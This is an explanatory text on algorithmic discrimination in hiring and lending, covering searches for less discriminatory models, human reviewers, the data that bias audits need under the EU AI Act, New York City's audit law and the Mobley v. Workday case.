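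A related problem is that an employer that rarely hired from B has little training data on how well B's members perform. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that lawyers and developers should separate true differences between people from errors in a model's estimates. British law often accepts a decision based on a true difference, at least when the criterion is neutral, but an employer has a much weaker defence if its model is less accurate about B. More records from B would reduce those errors, as would trial hires of some applicants whose predicted performance is uncertain.

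A developer can check how much accuracy each input adds, whether it is relevant to the job and how much it reveals about group membership. Commuting distance is a difficult case. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2016 that one company had found employees who lived near work stayed longer, while another had left distance out of its hiring model because neighbourhoods differ in racial make-up. Dropping an input for everyone carries little legal risk, but it can make the model less accurate about some people.

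The training objective sets what the model tries to get right. The usual objective is to make as few errors as possible. A developer can add a penalty for unequal selection rates:

minimise: error rate + k × gap in selection rates

A larger penalty weight k gives a smaller gap between groups' results and usually more errors. Training several ordinary models and comparing them afterwards is legally safer, because the penalty uses group data in training to equalise results.

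A lender can base its cut-off on the costs of mistakes. If it gains R from a loan that is repaid and loses L on a default, it breaks even when the chance of repayment is L/(L + R). *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) uses a rule of thumb that three good loans pay for one default, which gives a cut-off of 75%. At that cut-off, the lender in the loan example would approve its high scorers, who repay 80% of the time, and refuse its low scorers. A single cut-off based on costs is easy to defend as relevant, but Gillis and colleagues note that stricter cut-offs usually widen the gaps between groups. Separate cut-offs for each group can close the gaps, but they make group membership an input again.

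### Two equally accurate hiring models

An employer has trained two models, neither of which uses group membership as an input. It tests them on 1,000 past applicants from each group, of whom 400 in A and 300 in B would do the job well. (As in the loan example, a real employer would not know all of these outcomes.)

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from A | 400 (40%) | 380 (38%) |
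| Selected from B | 240 (24%) | 310 (31%) |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Capable applicants missed in A | 100 | 110 |
| Capable applicants missed in B | 140 | 105 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected from A | 100 | 90 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected from B | 80 | 115 |
| Correct decisions | 1,580 of 2,000 | 1,580 of 2,000 |

Both models are right 79% of the time, but only the second satisfies the four-fifths rule. Such pairs exist because accuracy depends only on the number of errors, here 420, and not on who is affected by them. The models might give the same results for strong and weak applicants but different results for close cases. For example, the first might give more weight to unbroken employment, and the second to a work sample. If both predict performance about equally well, switching between them barely changes accuracy. But it can greatly change the results for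 a group whose members more often take time off to care for children.

Researchers call this model multiplicity. Which model a developer ends up with often depends on chance, because training usually involves random choices, such as which records the program sees and in what order.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) work out when a smaller gap must lower a model's performance. They score a model by the share of capable people it selects minus the share of unsuitable people it selects, weighting the second share by how harmful those mistakes are. With equal weights, the first model scores 460/700 − 180/1,300, or about 0.52. A perfect model would score 1 and select 400 people from A and 300 from B. Equalising its selection rates with the smallest loss in score would mean adding 100 unsuitable people from B, which would lower the score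 by 100/1,300, to about 0.92.

Some rule with equal selection rates therefore performs at least as well as any model below 0.92. The first model is far below that limit, so its employer cannot call the gap mathematically unavoidable. But this calculation assumes that someone already knows who is capable, and it proves that a better rule exists without giving the employer a way to find it.

### How developers search

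The simplest search is to train the model many times, changing the random starting point or drawing a new sample of the records each time. The developer then keeps the models that perform well enough and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups on data not used for training. The developer uses group data only to compare finished models, so this is close to an audit. The employer still takes a legal risk by choosing a model for its effect on groups.

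Laufer and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records, with models that predicted who earned over $50,000. Picking the best of 100 decision trees narrowed the gap in selection rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points. For random forests, which combine many trees, the gap narrowed by one point or less and performance improved slightly. For logistic regression, the gap narrowed by 1.7 points and performance fell. On a German credit dataset of only 1,000 people, where the gap was already small, the search made no reliable difference. The hiring employer's reduction from 16 points to 7 is larger than retraining alone achieved in these tests, so it might require different inputs or a different type of model.

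An employer can't keep training models forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule. Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value the company puts on reducing the gap by one unit. The company can stop when:

expected reduction from one more model ≤ c/b

If training another model costs $100 and the company values each percentage point at $10,000, it stops once it expects to gain less than a hundredth of a point. The company doesn't know the expected reduction, so Hays and colleagues use the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit that holds with high probability and that the company can show to a court. On credit and housing data, each extra model gained only hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes the gains were tiny after fewer than ten.

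Gillis and colleagues use a more systematic method, which searches for the linear model (one that adds up weighted points for each fact) with the smallest gap in error rates among those that meet fixed performance limits. If the search runs to completion, it either finds that model or proves that none exists. They ran 18 audits on three datasets and found a less discriminatory model every time. One audit compared how often reliable borrowers with long and short credit histories were refused. The gap between the two groups fell from 13.9% to 3.3%.

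The gap also narrowed on fresh data in 15 of the 18 audits, but performance sometimes fell. In one audit of the German data, the alternative approved 62% of the people who would default, compared with 34% for the original model, an increase few lenders would accept.

### The limits of the search

A model that looks better on existing data is easy to find. Laufer and colleagues describe an absurd one that memorises the capable people in the employer's old records and accepts every later applicant. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap between groups on the new data, but nobody would use it. A flexible model can also memorise its data in less obvious ways that are hard to spot. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, and should be wary if it is much more complex than the original.

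Suppose instead that the two hiring models had looked identical during development, the employer had picked the first by chance, and the gap appeared only a year later. Laufer and colleagues think a court deciding whether the employer did wrong should use the data the employer had when it chose. A court deciding what the employer should do next has good reason to use all the data, including what was collected later.

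They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This gives companies less of an excuse for not searching than it seems to, because a fast method can come very close when it has full information about the population. A careful search can still miss the best candidate. When they picked the best of 100 random forests, their choice had the smallest gap on fresh data only 30% to 37% of the time. Punishing a company because it once considered and rejected a better model would therefore penalise companies that searched honestly.

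Another difficulty is deciding what counts as equal performance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group. The second hiring model passes, since each group has the same number of errors as before. Gillis and colleagues instead require that neither kind of error become more common overall. The second model fails that test, because it selects 15.8% of unsuitable applicants, up from 13.8%. It also selects 50 more people, which is a problem if the employer has time for only 640 interviews.

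American law doesn't specify which of these tests to use. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that in practice lenders may consider an alternative model if it performs within one or two percentage points of the original, if the difference could be due to chance, or if it still beats the company's previous model. The second hiring model would be accurate enough under the first two criteria, which compare it with the first model.

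*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have a duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models, since one exists "in nearly all cases". The experiments support that claim better for small improvements than for large ones. But the argument for putting the duty on companies does not depend on the size of the improvement, because a company, unlike a rejected applicant, can retrain the model cheaply.

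Some lenders already search for less discriminatory alternatives to their models. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that American financial institutions have a minimum of anti-discrimination practices that is largely absent in other industries, though their methods of testing and searching vary widely. These practices developed under regulators who have now withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement, so it is uncertain how long they will last.

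A failed search also doesn't prove that no alternative exists. Gillis and colleagues warn that ruling out linear alternatives on one dataset leaves open other kinds of model, other inputs and other outcomes. Like Hinsch, they worry that a company will choose the measure on which its own model looks best. They see even a successful search mainly as a reason to rebuild the model, not as an instruction to adopt the alternative it produced.

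### Whether human reviewers help

Human review gives people a hearing, but its effect on disparities is hard to predict, and the evidence points both ways.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take reports of child abuse and neglect see a risk score before they decide whether to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9%. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and made up for the tool's weaknesses. An earlier study of the same office, by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, used a technical fault that had made the tool display some wrong scores. Staff were more likely to overrule the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault.

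In other settings, reviewers have copied a system's bias. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races equally often. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Reviewers can also add their own bias, as the judges in Alex Albright's bail study did.

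The staff in Allegheny County had information that the score did not include, such as what the caller had just told them. Wilson's participants had little beyond a résumé and a recommendation. This may explain the different results, though the settings differ in many other ways. It suggests giving reviewers evidence that the model did not use and enough time to read it. An employer can also record overrides and compare them by group, as it would the model's own decisions.

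Human review also carries legal risk. A manager who excuses gaps in white applicants' résumés more readily than in other applicants' discriminates directly, even if the model was neutral. If the employer tells a manager to keep changing decisions until the groups' selection rates match, the manager is using group membership as an input.

### The data that audits need

A decision system's results change after release, so one audit is not enough. In one of Gillis and colleagues' tests, the best alternative narrowed a gap by 10.6 percentage points. When they simulated a market in which fewer people repaid, the reduction was only 4.4 points.

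An auditor needs to know which group people belong to in order to measure such gaps, but often nobody has recorded it. American lenders must ask mortgage applicants about race and sex, but they generally may not ask about race for other loans. Auditors therefore often estimate race from surnames and addresses, and errors can hide a gap or exaggerate one.

European data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing sensitive data, which includes ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so auditing for bias by sex or age is easier. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act made an exception that let the developers of high-risk systems, called providers, process sensitive data when they needed it to find and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the exception to a new Article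 4a and widened it.

The final wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them) and providers and deployers of other AI systems. They may process sensitive data only where this is "strictly necessary" and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, document why they needed them and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The article does not itself require the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

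The EU's data protection authorities had asked for the strict necessity limit in January, as the National Law Review reported, and legislators kept it. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, still counts the rules on sensitive data among the safeguards that the regulation "weakens or complicates".

For providers of high-risk systems, the new article's exception refers to the Act's rules on training, validation and testing data. An employer that uses a hiring system can rely on the wider provision to check the system's decisions. It is less clear that the system's developer can do so after release, even though the developer is the one with a duty to monitor the system.

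### Encrypted monitoring

In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) describe a way to measure gaps without showing the employer anyone's sensitive data. They developed it with InfoJobs, a job platform with more than 10 million candidates and 60,000 active companies. The method, multi-party computation, lets several organisations calculate a joint result while each keeps its own data secret.

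In a simple version, three candidates reach a shortlist, and each has a value of 1 if they belong to B and 0 if they don't. Their values are 1, 0 and 1. A computer splits each value into two random-looking numbers that add up to it once any hundreds are dropped. The first candidate's 1 becomes 37 and 64, the second's 0 becomes 12 and 88, and the third's 1 becomes 85 and 16. The platform receives 37, 12 and 85, which add up to 34 without the hundreds. An independent body receives 64, 88 and 16, which add up to 68. Neither can tell any candidate's group from its own numbers, but the two totals add up to 102, or 2 without the hundreds, which is the number of shortlisted candidates from B.

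Candidates may feel they have to agree when an employer asks for sensitive data, so their consent may not be valid. In the design by He and colleagues, candidates instead give consent to an independent third party after learning the result of their application, and the employer plays no part in collecting the data.

The design has weaknesses. Few people may volunteer their data, and those who do may differ from those who don't. A total can also expose individuals. If it shows that all three people on a shortlist are from group B, it reveals everyone's group. He and colleagues report that companies want guidance on how many candidates they need for a meaningful result.

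Small samples also cause false alarms. If the second hiring model, whose true ratio is 0.82, assessed 100 applicants from each group every month, its measured ratio would fall below 0.80 by chance in nearly half of the months. The first model, whose true ratio is 0.60, would pass in about one month in eleven. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes replacing fixed thresholds with statistical tests that account for group size and identify groups too small for any conclusion.

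### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to make employers publish figures on how their automated hiring and promotion tools treat different groups. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in these decisions. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year before an employer may use it. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but does not have to examine age or disability. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city about the tool.

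The law does not set a minimum ratio for a tool. An employer with the first hiring model could publish its ratio of 0.60 and keep using the model, though rejected applicants could then use that ratio as evidence for a discrimination claim.

Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough to be covered, and outsiders can't check their judgment.

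Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, since applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

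### Who answers for the result

An employer that buys its screening software from someone else is still subject to discrimination law. It chose the tool and made the decision, so a rejected applicant can sue it as if its own staff had done the screening. It is less clear whether she can also sue the supplier, which often knows far more about how the system works. Suppliers have settled some such claims. Chien and colleagues list a settlement by SafeRent, whose tenant-screening scores allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who paid with housing vouchers.

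*Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test case in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

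Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the disparate-impact claims go ahead because US employment law also covers an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday part of the job of rejecting candidates. She dismissed the intentional-discrimination claim because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate.

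In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim if Workday's software had denied them a recommendation since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July she extended the group to include people scored or ranked by HiredScore, a screening product Workday had bought.

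None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated. To win on disparate impact, the applicants must still identify a feature of the software that disadvantaged older people, and Workday can try to justify that feature. Workday's customers set up the software differently, so a gap at one company may not appear at another. But if the agency theory survives, a supplier that never tested its models could have to defend them in court alongside the employers that bought them.
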